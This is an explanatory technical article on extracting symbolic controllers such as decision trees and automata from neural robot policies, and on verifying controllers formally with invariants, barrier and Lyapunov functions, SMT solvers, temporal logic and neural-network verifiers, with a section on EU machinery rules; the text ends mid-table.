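# Translating neural robot controllers into symbolic form for verifiability and interpretability

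## Neural controllers, symbolic controllers and the translation between them

A robot controller, which machine-learning researchers call a policy, is a function that maps what a robot senses, or an estimate of its state, to its next action. Engineers long wrote controllers by hand as equations or rules, but many are now neural networks that learn from trial and error or from demonstrations. These networks can perform very well, but a reader can learn almost nothing from their weights about what the robot will do, and it is hard to prove anything about them. One response is to translate the trained network into a second controller that behaves nearly the same way but takes the form of a decision tree, a formula, a program or a state machine.

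People want symbolic controllers for two reasons, which are easy to confuse. Some want to prove that the robot will behave in a certain way (verifiability), and others want to understand how the controller decides (interpretability). A controller can have either property without the other.

### A pole on a cart

A cart with a pole hinged to its top runs along a straight track. The controller has to keep the pole from falling over, and it can only push the cart left or right. Barto, Sutton and Anderson used this task in 1983 to test a learning system, and it is still a standard exercise.

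Four numbers make up the state: the cart's position $x$, its velocity $v$, the pole's angle from upright $\theta$, and the pole's angular velocity $\omega$. The action $a$ is a sideways force on the cart. The dynamics are the physics that carry one state into the next. For a frictionless cart of mass $M$ and a pole of mass $m$ and half-length $l$, they are $\dot x = v$, $\dot\theta = \omega$ and

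$$\dot\omega = \frac{g\sin\theta - \cos\theta\,\dfrac{a + m l\,\omega^2\sin\theta}{M+m}}{l\left(\dfrac{4}{3} - \dfrac{m\cos^2\theta}{M+m}\right)}, \qquad \dot v = \frac{a + m l\,(\omega^2\sin\theta - \dot\omega\cos\theta)}{M+m}.$$

With the usual benchmark values (a 1 kg cart and a 0.1 kg pole with a half-length of 0.5 m), the first equation is roughly $\dot\omega \approx 15.8\,\theta - 1.46\,a$ near the upright position, with $\theta$ in radians and $a$ in newtons. The task is hard because the first term accelerates a leaning pole in the direction of its lean, and once it is falling, the angle doubles about every 0.17 seconds. The second term lets a controller counter this, since pushing the cart towards the lean tips the pole back.

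A computer runs the controller $\pi$ at short fixed intervals, so the whole system, called the closed loop, follows the rule $s_{t+1} = f(s_t, \pi(s_t))$, where $f$ is the dynamics over one interval. Each push changes the state in which the controller chooses the next one, so a controller should be judged by the sequence of states it produces. A controller that picks the right push in 99 states out of 100 can still drop the pole if it cannot recover from its mistake in the hundredth.

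In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) built both a neural and a symbolic controller for a version of this task in which the cart must also travel to the right. The neural controller has a single hidden layer and chooses between a force of −1 and a force of +1. A network of this kind computes $h = \phi(Ws + b)$, where $W$ and $b$ hold learned weights and $\phi$ is a simple nonlinear function. It then turns a second weighted sum, over $h$, into a probability for each push. With, say, 64 hidden units, the network has 450 learned numbers, and a given push can't be traced to any small group of them.

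From this network they extracted a three-node decision tree, with one test and two leaves. A tree of that size can encode only one rule, such as "if $\omega \le c$, push left; otherwise push right". Both controllers earned the maximum reward of 200, which means the pole never fell.

A tree can be small enough to understand at a glance and still lack the property an engineer hoped to prove. Bastani and colleagues then trained a controller without the rightward motion, extracted a tree as before, and tried to verify that the closed loop was stable, meaning that the system settles back to upright rest from any state close enough to it. The tree again earned a perfect reward, but neither it nor the network was stable. The reward required only that the pole stay above a certain height, which it can do while swaying forever.

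The same experiments also include the opposite case. The tree extracted for the video game Pong had 769 nodes, and few people would learn much by reading it. Yet for a given game state, software could compute in under three seconds how far the inputs would have to shift before the tree's action changed. This computation relies on the tree's structure and does not require the tree to be readable.

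### Neural engine, symbol engine, and the word "symbolic"

In *Neuro-Symbolic Robotics*, Ugur, Ahmetoglu and colleagues survey how roboticists combine neural networks with explicit rules, and their vocabulary is useful here. The manuscript is undated, but its newest references are from 2025, and Ugur's research group, Colors Lab, still listed it as "to be submitted" in its *Publications* list in March 2026. It is best treated as a preprint from about 2025 that had not yet been through journal review.

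They define a neural engine as a neural network that a robot uses to discriminate or to generate. Its inputs, outputs and intermediate representations may be continuous or symbolic. They define a symbol engine broadly, as any method or algorithm that manipulates symbols. Examples include decision trees, search trees for looking several steps ahead, operations over a domain-specific language (a small programming language for one kind of task), and complete planners that use the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a standard notation for actions, their preconditions and their effects. A planner that works out how to clear a table and a three-node tree have little in common except that both apply explicit rules.

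The sources use "symbolic" in different senses. Ugur and colleagues call a representation symbolic when it encodes perception, action or state in a discrete space. The cart-pole tree counts as a symbol engine by their list, but its four inputs are real numbers. A measurement becomes a yes or a no only inside the tree, through the test $\omega \le c$, so "symbolic" here describes the form of the computation and not its input data. Bastani and colleagues use the word in another sense when they write that their Pong tree works on a "symbolic state space". They mean the positions and velocities of the ball and paddle, as opposed to the pixels of the screen, and those quantities are also continuous.

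A sensor can measure the pole's angle more or less directly, so a tree that compares the angle with a threshold needs no further interpretation. But a rule that begins "if the cup is in the gripper" requires some way to decide from camera images or touch sensors whether the cup is there. Connecting a symbol with the sensor readings that make it true is the symbol grounding problem. Ugur and colleagues describe how a logically correct plan can still fail when a robot carries it out, because the symbols are too coarse to capture what is happening in the robot's surroundings. Much of the research on translated controllers avoids this difficulty by choosing tasks whose inputs are already a handful of meaningful numbers.

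### Translation among the ways of combining the two

Ugur and colleagues sort neuro-symbolic robots into four groups by how their neural and symbol engines support each other. In the intertwined group, the neural engine produces the symbols, rules or programs that the symbol engine uses. DeepSym, a system from Ugur's group, is an example. A network with a binary middle layer learned object categories from a robot's interactions with objects on a table. The researchers trained a decision tree on those categories and turned each path through the tree into an operator that a standard planner could use, for instance to build towers.

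In coupled systems, both engines run while the robot acts. Their leading example is SayCan, an early robot system built on a large language model. The language model proposed possible actions for an instruction, and a separate learned function rated each one by whether the robot could carry it out in its current surroundings. They call a system nonuniform if one of the engines is missing or does only part of its job. They place Google's RT-2, a network that turns images and instructions into robot commands, in this group, and judge the plans of such systems "neither explainable nor verifiable" because no symbol engine handles them.

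Translation, the remaining group, differs from the others in that the neural network already holds a complete solution before the symbolic part begins. In the cart-pole experiment, the network supplies the behaviour, and the finished decision tree can control the cart without the network. DeepSym also contains a decision tree, but its network supplies the vocabulary for a planner.

Symbolic controllers can also be translated into neural ones. Sun and Shoukry (2024), one of two works that the survey lists under this reverse translation, built specifications in temporal logic (a logic for statements about what must always or eventually happen) into the training of a set of networks, so that each network corresponds to a particular symbolic representation. The aim was to keep the symbolic model's correctness guarantees while coping with new workspaces and with errors in the model of the robot.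 Anderson, Verma, Dillig and Chaudhuri (2020) turned a verifiable symbolic policy into a neural one, improved it by gradient updates, and translated the result back into symbolic form. They did this because gradient methods improve networks easily, while the symbolic form is the one their verifier can handle.

### Why translate, and who has done it

Ugur and colleagues argue for translation because robots under neural control generally lack "explainability, interpretability, and verifiability", whereas people can explain the steps of a symbolic computation and prove them correct. They also argue that leaving a neural network in control and explaining its outputs afterwards may not give explanations reliable enough to persuade anyone to put the network in an actual robot.

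They define their two engines with some care but do not define verification, interpretability or explanation, which are different things. Verification checks whether a controller, combined with a model of the robot's dynamics, satisfies a precisely stated property. A solver can do this without anyone looking at the controller. Interpretability depends on the person reading the controller as well as the controller itself, so it can only be tested with people. An explanation is often narrower than either, covering only why the robot did one particular thing. Translation may help with all three, but success with one is not evidence of success with another.

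The survey cites five works under translation from neural to symbolic, and their aims divide along this line:

- Verma, Marpally and Srivastava (2021), in *Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents*, watch an agent act, put queries to it, and produce a description of what it can do in terms that a user knows. They ran a user study, and the motive is interpretability.
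- Bastani and colleagues extract decision trees. The survey credits them with both explainability and verifiability, but they themselves set their work apart from earlier tree extraction on the ground that it had aimed at interpretability and theirs aims at verification.
- Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) extract a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states and rules for moving between them, from a recurrent network, which is a network with an internal memory.
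- Kaadoud, Rougier and Alexandre (2022) also obtain an automaton from a recurrent network, by clustering its internal states. It captures the grammar behind the sequences on which the network was trained, and the stated reasons are transparency and trust.
- Carr, Jansen and Topcu (2020), in *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints*, turn a recurrent controller into a state machine so that existing verification tools can check it against a specification.

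Some of this work fits the topic only loosely. Verma and colleagues produce a description of an agent, not a controller that could replace it, and their method also covers agents that choose actions by search, without a neural network. The two automata papers, one by Weiss and co-authors and the other by Kaadoud and co-authors, are about networks that process sequences, and robot control is only one possible application.

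Little of this work involves physical robots. Bastani and colleagues worked with two versions of Pong, the cart-pole and a simulated running robot. Carr and colleagues ran numerical experiments on standard decision problems in which the agent sees only part of the state. Ugur and colleagues report no trial on a physical robot for any of the five works. A real cart has friction, a delay between sensing and pushing, and a noisy angle sensor, and the five works offer almost no evidence on whether a translated controller can cope with these. Research is sparse across neurosymbolic robotics, but translation has received the least, whereas the survey's intertwined group has dozens of works. The organisers of *Neuro-Symbolic Robotics in the Age of Foundational Models*, a 2026 workshop at the International Conference on Development and Learning (ICDL), include Ugur and still describe neurosymbolic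 methods as "relatively unexplored within robotics".

### Rule extraction before robots

Extracting rules from trained neural networks is a much older idea than deep learning, and Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995) had already surveyed and critiqued many methods for doing it. Most of the networks were classifiers, and the usual complaint was that an expert could not check their reasoning. The survey's best-known distinction is between decompositional methods, which derive rules from the weights of individual units and then combine them, and pedagogical methods, which treat the network as a black box and learn rules from its outputs. Eclectic methods mix the two. Craven and Shavlik's TREPAN (1996) is the pedagogical method closest to present work on controllers. It uses the trained network as an oracle and grows a decision tree to match the network's outputs. When a branch of the tree has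 too few examples left, TREPAN can generate new inputs and have the network label them. At each step, it expands the leaf $n$ with the largest value of $\text{reach}(n) \times (1 - \text{fidelity}(n))$, where reach is the share of inputs that arrive at that leaf and fidelity is the share of those on which the tree and network agree.

Over the same period, researchers were extracting state machines from networks with memory. Carr and colleagues trace this work back to Zeng and co-workers in 1993 and object that none of it, up to and including Weiss and colleagues, connected the extracted machine to formal verification. *Symbols and Neurons*, a review by Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano of symbolic methods for explaining deep networks between 2017 and mid-2025, still treats extraction as one of three main branches, alongside building prior knowledge into a network and designing hybrids from the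 start. The classifier methods assumed that a model's answers do not affect which input comes next, which is why TREPAN could weight its leaves by how often inputs reached them. This assumption fails for controllers. On the cart, a single error by the tree sends the pole into states that the network would never have visited, so agreement on the network's own states is little evidence of how the tree will behave there.

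## What it means to verify a robot controller

Verifying a controller means proving that the closed loop meets a specification for every state and disturbance in a stated set. The proof needs a model of the dynamics, such as the cart-pole equations, and a specification, which is the desired property written in mathematics or logic. It also needs a set of starting states and a bound on disturbances such as gusts, bumps and uneven friction. Changing any of these can make the conclusion false.

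A one-dimensional example is small enough to prove by hand. A robot has to hold its position on a line, and $x$ is its distance from the target. Without control, the error grows by a tenth at every step. The controller adds a correction $u$, and an unpredictable disturbance $w$ pushes the robot by up to 0.1 in either direction:

$$x' = 1.1x + u + w, \qquad |w| \le 0.1.$$

The specification is that $|x|$ never exceeds 1, and the robot may start anywhere in the interval $[-1, 1]$. With the controller $u = -0.6x$, the closed loop becomes $x' = 0.5x + w$. If $|x| \le 1$, then $|x'| \le 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6$, so the next state is also in the interval. The same argument applies to every later state. The interval is an inductive invariant because it contains every starting state and no unsafe one, and the closed loop never leaves it. This calculation covers infinitely many starting points and disturbance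 sequences for unlimited time, which no number of simulated runs could do.

### Where testing and proof disagree

Bastani and colleagues used formal verification to find a failure that testing had missed. They built a toy version of Pong in which a wall replaces the opponent, trained a network to play it, and extracted a 31-node decision tree from the network. The tree played perfectly in simulation, but Z3, an SMT solver (a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints can all be true at once), found a game that the tree loses. If the ball starts near one side, the paddle can keep switching direction and fail to reach it.

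A counterexample of this kind can guide repair. The researchers used it to find a region where the tree took a clearly bad action, and they added a node at the top of the tree to override that action. Lengthening the paddle from 8 units to 9 also fixed the problem. After each repair, the solver proved in under five seconds that the controller never loses. The original network did not fail on this counterexample, so the translation had introduced the fault. The researchers could not tell whether the network had faults of its own.

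Some methods search for failures more cleverly than random testing. One is falsification, which *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes as looking for an input that makes the system violate its specification. Falsification is good at finding bugs, but failing to find one does not prove that the system meets its specification.

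### Kinds of property

A safety property requires that something bad never happens. If $S_0$ is the set of starting states and $S_u$ the set of unsafe ones, it has the form

$$s_0 \in S_0 \;\Rightarrow\; s_t \notin S_u \quad \text{for all } t \ge 0,$$

whatever the disturbances do within their bounds. For the cart-pole, the unsafe states are those in which the pole leans too far. Bastani and colleagues treat this as a small version of a problem for walking robots, where an engineer might want the robot to run as fast as possible and a proof that it never falls.

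For a system to be stable, there must be a region $U$ around the goal, called the region of attraction, from which it always settles there:

$$s(0) \in U \;\Rightarrow\; \lim_{t\to\infty} s(t) = 0,$$

with the goal placed at zero. A drone that returns to a steady hover after a gust is stable in this sense. Safety and stability are independent: the pole that sways forever is safe and unstable, while a drone could settle into a perfect hover after swinging through a wall.

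Robustness to input error concerns the controller alone. A controller $\pi$ is $\varepsilon$-robust at a state $s_0$ if

$$\pi(s) = \pi(s_0) \quad \text{whenever } \|s - s_0\|_\infty \le \varepsilon,$$

so that no error of up to $\varepsilon$ in any of the inputs changes the action. For a robot arm, this could mean that a slightly misread joint angle never turns "close the gripper" into "open the gripper". Bastani and colleagues checked this property for Atari Pong because they had no model of the game's dynamics, and at five random states they found values of $\varepsilon$ from 0.5 to 2.8. Robustness is weaker than it sounds. The unchanged action may be the wrong one, and a tree that chooses between two pushes must have states on the threshold where the smallest error changes its choice. The word also has a different meaning in control theory, where it usually refers to the whole closed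 loop.

Many robot tasks involve an order of events, and for these engineers use temporal logic. Linear temporal logic (LTL) starts from atomic propositions, which are simple yes-or-no facts about a state, and combines them with "and", "or", "not" and "implies". It adds operators for time: $\Box p$ means that $p$ always holds, $\Diamond p$ that it holds now or at some later time, $\bigcirc p$ that it holds at the next step, and $p\,\mathcal{U}\,q$ that $p$ holds until $q$ does, with $q$ certain to come. Manganaris and colleagues give the example of an office robot that must keep returning to two offices, stay out of the conference room when it is busy, and visit the break room at least once. With brackets added for clarity, the task is

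$$\Box\Diamond O_1 \wedge \Box\Diamond O_2 \wedge \Box(C_{\text{busy}} \Rightarrow \neg C) \wedge \Diamond B.$$

The combination $\Box\Diamond O_1$ means that at every moment the robot will eventually visit office 1, so it visits the office infinitely often. If the robot and building have a finite number of states, a model checker can explore every possible execution and either confirm the formula or return an execution that violates it.

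Signal temporal logic (STL) extends this to measured quantities and clock time. Its basic statements compare a function of the state with a threshold, and its operators have time limits. For example, "The drone reaches its dock within 30 seconds" becomes $\Diamond_{[0,30]}(0.1 - d \ge 0)$, where $d$ is the distance to the dock in metres. STL also gives a numerical score for how strongly a run satisfies or violates a formula, and researchers call this score robustness too.

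### Inductive invariants and barrier functions

The invariant was easy to guess for the robot on a line, but with more state variables, a computer has to search for one. Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, ran such a search for a pendulum that a controller must hold upright. The pendulum's state is its angle $\eta$ and angular velocity $\omega$. The angle starts within 20° of zero and the velocity within 20° per second of zero. A state is unsafe if the angle reaches 90° or the velocity reaches 90° per second. The controller is a formula they had fitted to a trained network, $a = -12.05\,\eta - 5.87\,\omega$.

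They looked for a barrier function $E$, which assigns a number to every state and satisfies three conditions:

$$E(s) > 0 \text{ for } s \in S_u, \qquad E(s) \le 0 \text{ for } s \in S_0, \qquad E(s') - E(s) \le 0 \text{ for every step } s \to s'.$$

The pendulum starts where $E$ is zero or negative, and no step can increase $E$, so $E$ never becomes positive. The set where $E(s) \le 0$ is therefore an inductive invariant. Since $E$ is positive in every unsafe state, the pendulum never reaches one.

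To find $E$, the user chooses a template, such as all polynomials in $\eta$ and $\omega$ up to degree four, and leaves the coefficients unknown. The three conditions become constraints on the coefficients. If two polynomials satisfy these constraints, so does any weighted average of them, so the search is a convex optimisation problem that standard solvers handle efficiently. A higher degree can describe more complicated safe sets but makes the problem harder to solve.

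The set that the solver found for the pendulum is much smaller than the set of safe states. Some of the safe states outside it probably lead to a fall, even though the pendulum hasn't fallen yet. An invariant is also defined relative to one specification. When Zhu and colleagues narrowed the limits from 90 degrees to 30, as a Segway might require, the old invariant contained states that were now unsafe, and they had to find a new controller and a new invariant.

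A system may be safe even if the solver finds no barrier function, as with the robot on a line. A disturbance can move the robot from 0 to any point within 0.1, and another can move it back. Since $E$ may not increase on either step, it must have the same value at all those points, and a polynomial that is constant on an interval is constant everywhere. A constant can't be positive on the unsafe states and zero or negative on the starting states, so no polynomial meets all three conditions for this robot, even though the interval from −1 to 1 is invariant. It would be enough to require that $E$ stay at or below zero once it is there. $E = x^2 - 1$ meets this weaker condition, but the search for such functions is no longer convex.

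### Lyapunov functions and sums of squares

A Lyapunov function $V$ is an energy-like quantity that is zero at the goal, positive elsewhere, and decreasing along every trajectory, so the system has to settle at the goal. For the robot on a line without disturbances, $V = x^2$ works because each step multiplies it by a quarter. With disturbances, $|x'| \le 0.5|x| + 0.1$, and this bound is smaller than $|x|$ only when $|x| > 0.2$. We can then prove only that the robot approaches the band between −0.2 and 0.2, because disturbances may keep it from coming to rest at the goal.

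For the cart-pole, Bastani and colleagues used an iterative linear quadratic regulator as the oracle instead of their neural network, because both the network and the tree extracted from it let the pole sway. The regulator is a method from classical control that computes actions from a model of the dynamics. They extracted a three-node tree from the regulator, with linear formulas for the force in its leaves instead of fixed pushes. The stability result below therefore applies to a tree that imitates a classical controller rather than a neural network.

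Close to upright, only one leaf of the tree applies, so the controller there is a single linear formula and the closed loop is approximately $\dot s = As$ for some matrix $A$. The researchers tried functions of the form $V(s) = s^T P s$ and looked for a matrix $P$ such that, for all $s$,

$$s^T P s \ge \|s\|^2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad s^T P A s \le -\|s\|^2.$$

The left inequality makes $V$ positive away from the goal, and the right one makes $V$ decrease over time, because $\dot V = 2 s^T P A s$ for linear dynamics.

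They then kept $P$ and returned to nonlinear dynamics $f_\pi$, to find out how far from upright $V$ continues to fall. This means finding the largest $\rho$ for which some quadratic function $\lambda(s) = s^T \Lambda s$ satisfies, for all $s$,

$$\lambda(s)\; s^T P f_\pi(s) \;\le\; (V(s) - \rho)\,\|s\|^2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \lambda(s) \ge 0.$$

Wherever $V(s) < \rho$, except at the goal, the term with $\rho$ is negative, so the product on the left must also be negative. Since $\lambda(s)$ can't be negative, $s^T P f_\pi(s)$ must be negative, so $V$ falls. Where $V(s) > \rho$, the term with $\rho$ is positive, which allows $V$ to rise.

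Each of these conditions requires that some polynomial never drop below zero. Checking this is hard in general, so the solver looks for a way to write the polynomial as a sum of squares, which can't be negative. For example, $x^2 - 2xy + 2y^2$ equals $(x-y)^2 + y^2$. Finding such a decomposition is again a convex problem.

The solver took 3.9 seconds and returned $\rho = 3.75$. This guarantees that the pole settles from any state in which all four state variables are at most 0.03 in absolute value, or about 1.7 degrees for the angle. The proof uses a degree-5 polynomial approximation of the real dynamics. It also has a small gap in how it treats the tree. Bastani and colleagues take the linear formula's region of attraction and keep the part where the tree uses that formula. But a trajectory can start in that part and cross into states handled by the other leaf while $V$ is still falling.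 Restricting the claim to a level set of $V$ that fits entirely inside the leaf would close the gap.

### Checking a fixed number of steps

An SMT solver can check a controller without an invariant or a Lyapunov function if the engineer fixes the number of steps in advance. The engineer introduces variables for the state at each step and writes constraints for the starting set, the dynamics and the controller, plus one requiring the specification to fail at some step. If the constraints can't all hold, no run of that length violates the specification. Otherwise the solver returns a run that does. A decision tree is easy to encode this way because each path from root to leaf is a list of threshold tests followed by an action.

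Bastani and colleagues checked their rightward-moving cart-pole tree this way for ten steps, starting with all four numbers between −0.05 and 0.05. They replaced the dynamics with a linear approximation, which is accurate while the pole is nearly upright, and Z3 finished the proof in 1.5 seconds. Each step lasts 0.02 seconds in the standard benchmark, so if the experiment kept that setting, the proof covers only 0.2 seconds of a four-second episode. A controller that did nothing would also pass, because by the linearised equation a pole that starts within those limits and receives no push leans by only about 4.5 degrees in that time, and the benchmark allows 12.

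The robot on a line shows how a short check can mislead. Suppose the robot starts at 0, the specification is $|x| \le 0.19$, and the disturbance is 0.1 at every step. The robot then moves to 0.1, 0.15, 0.175, 0.1875 and 0.194. It first violates the specification at the fifth step, so a four-step check misses the violation.

A check over a limited number of steps can support a claim about unlimited time if each run ends in a state from which another can start. In the toy Pong proof, the ball always has a vertical speed of at least 1 unit per step and the screen is 20 units high, so the ball needs at most 40 steps to travel down and back up. The solver only had to show that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen returns there within 40 steps. The same result then applies again, so the paddle never misses.

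### Errors in the model, the sensors and the timing

All these proofs are about a model, and the robot may not match it. Suppose the growth factor of the robot on a line is actually $k$ instead of 1.1. The closed loop is then $x' = (k - 0.6)x + w$, and the interval remains invariant for $k$ up to 1.5. At 1.6, the error no longer shrinks between steps, and a steady disturbance pushes the robot out of the interval within eleven steps even if it starts on target. The proof for 1.1 is still mathematically valid, but it doesn't apply to this robot.

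Approximations inside the proof can cause the same problem. Zhu and colleagues compute each new state by Euler's method, which multiplies the current rate of change by the time step and adds the result to the current state. They warn that this can be a poor approximation when the dynamics are highly nonlinear. They also estimate disturbance bounds by fitting normal distributions to data. A normal distribution has no largest value, so disturbances will sometimes exceed any bound taken from it, and the certainty of the proof depends on a statistical estimate.

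The controller also acts on a measurement, which may be wrong. If the sensor reports $x + e$, the closed loop becomes $x' = 0.5x - 0.6e + w$. A sensor error of up to 0.1 raises the bound on the next state from 0.6 to 0.66, which is harmless here because the original proof left a large margin. That margin must also cover any difference between the controller in the proof and the one that runs on the robot.

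Delay has a larger effect in this example. If a measurement takes one step to reach the controller, a robot that starts at $x = 1$ receives no correction at first and can drift to $1.1 + 0.1 = 1.2$, outside the interval. An engineer can add sensor error and delay to the model and prove the property again, but must first think to include them and estimate their size.

### Specifications that miss the intent

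Even when a proof is correct and the model is accurate, the specification can describe the wrong behavior. The conference-room rule for the office robot shows how easily this happens. Manganaris and colleagues write it without brackets, as $\Box C_{\text{busy}} \Rightarrow \neg C$, and their caption makes the intended meaning clear. But $\Box$ usually applies only to what directly follows it, so software that follows this convention would interpret the rule to mean that if the room is always busy, the robot is not in it at the start. A robot could satisfy that and still interrupt a meeting, as long as the room is free at some point during the day.

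Most people who know what a robot should do can't write temporal logic, so researchers are building programs that translate ordinary language into formulas. *NeuroNL2LTL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) combines a neural translator with a formal checker. The translator writes each requirement in a restricted language with words such as "always" and "until", and a fixed parser converts the result into linear temporal logic (LTL). The checker then rejects unsatisfiable formulas, which no behaviour could meet, and trivial ones, which every behaviour meets.

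Neither check can establish that the formula means what the person intended, as Quansah and Bonnah acknowledge. On test requirements from thirteen fields, including robotics, 86.2% of the outputs passed every check, but only 27.8% had the same meaning as the reference formula. Of the wrong translations, 71.6% got past the checker. When the researchers examined 100 of these, the most common fault was an operator with the wrong scope, as in the conference-room rule. An engineer who verified a controller against one of these formulas would have a valid proof, but of the wrong requirement.

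Newer models do much better at translating robot instructions into temporal logic, although the tests differ and the scores are not directly comparable. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse et al., 2026) tests two large commercial models on three benchmarks. Claude Opus 5.5 gave a formula equivalent to the reference in 91.0%, 74.0% and 97.2% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra in 88.5%, 73.3% and 96.2%. The lowest scores came from nested formulas with unfamiliar structures. The paper also presents a small translator that can produce only well-formed formulas, and it was right in 80.0%, 66.3% and 95.4% of cases on the same benchmarks. All these scores measure agreement with a reference formula, which may not capture what the person who wrote it intended.

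### What the rules on machinery require

Machines sold in the EU, including most industrial robots, must comply with *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) from 20 January 2027. It has special rules for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", and some of these rules apply when machine learning performs a safety function. A safety function is a protective measure whose failure could increase a risk, such as stopping an arm when a person comes near. An outside body must assess whether such safety components conform, according to the European Parliament's summary of the law, *Regulation on machinery products*. A learned controller that only makes a robot walk faster, while a conventional system handles emergency stops, would not obviously fall under that rule.

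The regulation also sets requirements for the control systems of self-evolving machines that work with some autonomy. These systems must not make the machine act "beyond its defined task and movement space". They must allow data on safety-related decisions to be recorded and kept for a year, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times. Where relevant, the machine must also communicate what it will do and why in a way its operators can understand.

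The limit on movement is nearly a safety specification. An engineer could write it as $\Box(p \in W)$, where $p$ is the position of the moving parts and $W$ is the permitted space. A proof would be good evidence that the machine complies, though the regulation does not require one. A proof does not help meet the duty to communicate reasons, because that duty concerns what operators understand.

These requirements may grow. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amends both the machinery rules and the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. EUROGIP, a French workplace safety organisation, explains in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* that the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems must be added to the machinery rules by 2 August 2028. Their exact content depends on legislation that the European Commission has yet to adopt.

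Two international documents apply alongside the law. ISO 10218, revised in 2025, sets safety requirements for industrial robots and the installations around them. ISO/IEC TR 5469, from 2024, covers functional safety and AI, including how conventional safety functions can guard equipment that an AI system controls. As a technical report, it offers only guidance, so it can't require a manufacturer to choose a symbolic controller.

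The EU regulation doesn't favour a symbolic form either. Its special rules depend on whether a machine's behaviour evolves through machine learning. The wording leaves unclear how to classify a controller that never changes after installation, whether it is a neural network with frozen weights or a decision tree that an algorithm extracted from a network.

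## Verifying the neural network directly

An engineer who can prove a property of a neural network directly doesn't need to translate the network to prove it. When Bastani and colleagues extracted their decision trees in 2018, such proofs were slow, and the best-known solver checked one decision of the network at a time. Several tools can now prove within seconds that a small network keeps a simulated system safe for a short time, so fewer cases require translation for verification.

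### Why networks are hard to check

Many of these networks consist of rectified linear units (ReLUs). Each unit computes a weighted sum $z$ of its inputs and outputs $\max(0, z)$, so it is either off (output 0) or on (output $z$). For any fixed pattern of on and off units, the network reduces to one linear formula. The network is therefore piecewise linear, dividing the state space into regions with a formula in each, much like a decision tree with linear formulas in its leaves. But it can have far more pieces than a small tree. A three-node tree has two leaves, while a network with $N$ units has up to $2^N$ patterns, or 1,048,576 for 20 units. Networks with smooth units such as tanh have no linear pieces, so verification tools have to enclose their curves between simpler functions.

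Many of the patterns never occur. Two units are enough to compute the controller $u = -0.6x$ for the robot on a line:

$$u = -0.6\max(0, x) + 0.6\max(0, -x).$$

Two on/off units give four conceivable patterns, but in this network no value of $x$ turns both units on, and both are off only at $x = 0$. In a larger network, just working out which patterns can occur takes a lot of computation. The general problem is NP-complete, so every known method can take exponentially long in the worst case.

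Feedback adds another difficulty. Suppose a tool records only the range of each quantity. If $x$ lies between −1 and 1, each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, so $u$ lies between −0.6 and 0.6. Adding the worst cases bounds the next state by $1.1 + 0.6 + 0.1 = 1.8$. The robot could only get that far if the controller pushed it away from the target. This never happens, but the tool can't rule it out because it doesn't record how $u$ depends on $x$. The bound grows to 3.16 at the second step and about 16 at the fifth, although the real robot stays within 0.6 of the target from the first step on.

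### From exhaustive search to branch and bound

Reluplex, a 2017 solver against which Bastani and colleagues timed their trees, was an early attempt to handle the on-off patterns systematically. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints. It first lets a unit's input and output violate the ReLU rule, then repairs the violations. It splits the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case only when repairs keep failing. Its main test was ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks, each with five inputs and 300 units, that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the original checks took from seconds to days, and that some never finished. *Bounded Model Checking of Deep Neural Network Controllers* (2020) reported that Reluplex and Z3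 were poorly suited to proving controllers safe, and proposed computing the network's possible outputs from a symbolic description of its pieces.

The strongest tools now avoid listing patterns for as long as they can. If a unit's input $z$ lies between $l < 0$ and $h > 0$, two straight lines enclose its output:

$$\alpha z \;\le\; \max(0, z) \;\le\; \frac{h\,(z - l)}{h - l}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

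A tool carries such lines through the network layer by layer and ends up with two linear functions of the input that enclose the network's output. It can adjust $\alpha$ for each unit to tighten them. For the two-unit controller with $\alpha = 0.5$, this gives

$$-0.6x - 0.3 \;\le\; u \;\le\; -0.6x + 0.3.$$

The next state is then $0.5x$ plus an error of at most 0.4, so it stays between −0.9 and 0.9. This proves that the interval from −1 to 1 is invariant, which was not possible using the ranges alone.

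If the bounds are too loose, the tool uses branch and bound, which divides the problem and bounds each part separately. Splitting the interval at $x = 0$ fixes both units on either side, and the bound drops to its true value of 0.6. The tool stops when it has proved the property for every part or found a counterexample in one, but the number of parts can still grow very quickly.

Kaulen and colleagues compared seven tools and observed that the best ones are converging on this combination, with the bounds computed on graphics processors. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 2,575 problems in the main track, 1,493 with a proof and 1,082 with a counterexample. The competition also included an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but this is little evidence that robot controllers of that size can be verified. In a typical image problem, the tool checks whether small changes to one picture can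 alter its label. In one of the control benchmarks, it must check that a safety certificate holds over an entire bounded state space, and the networks have only 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and two to six state variables.

Verifiers can be wrong. NeuralSAT, which came second, gave five results that the organisers counted as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. When they allowed for small rounding errors in replaying counterexamples, that number rose to 17, and only α,β-CROWN and one other tool had none. Some counterexamples violated the property on one computer but satisfied it on another. In the long term, the organisers want tools to supply proofs with their "safe" verdicts so that a separate program can check them.

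### Following the closed loop

A tool can verify a controller in operation by computing reachable sets, each of which encloses every state the system could be in at a given time. It starts with the initial states and bounds the network's output over them. It then encloses all the motions that the dynamics allow until the next control step, often with Taylor models, which are polynomials with an error interval added. The tool repeats the process from the resulting set. If no set along the way contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for the time covered.

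Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, ran four such tools on twelve benchmarks. Half of them show the range of results:

| System | State variables | Hidden layers | Time covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 of 20 units | 5 s, 50 steps | All four tools proved it, in 0.1 to 3.2 s |
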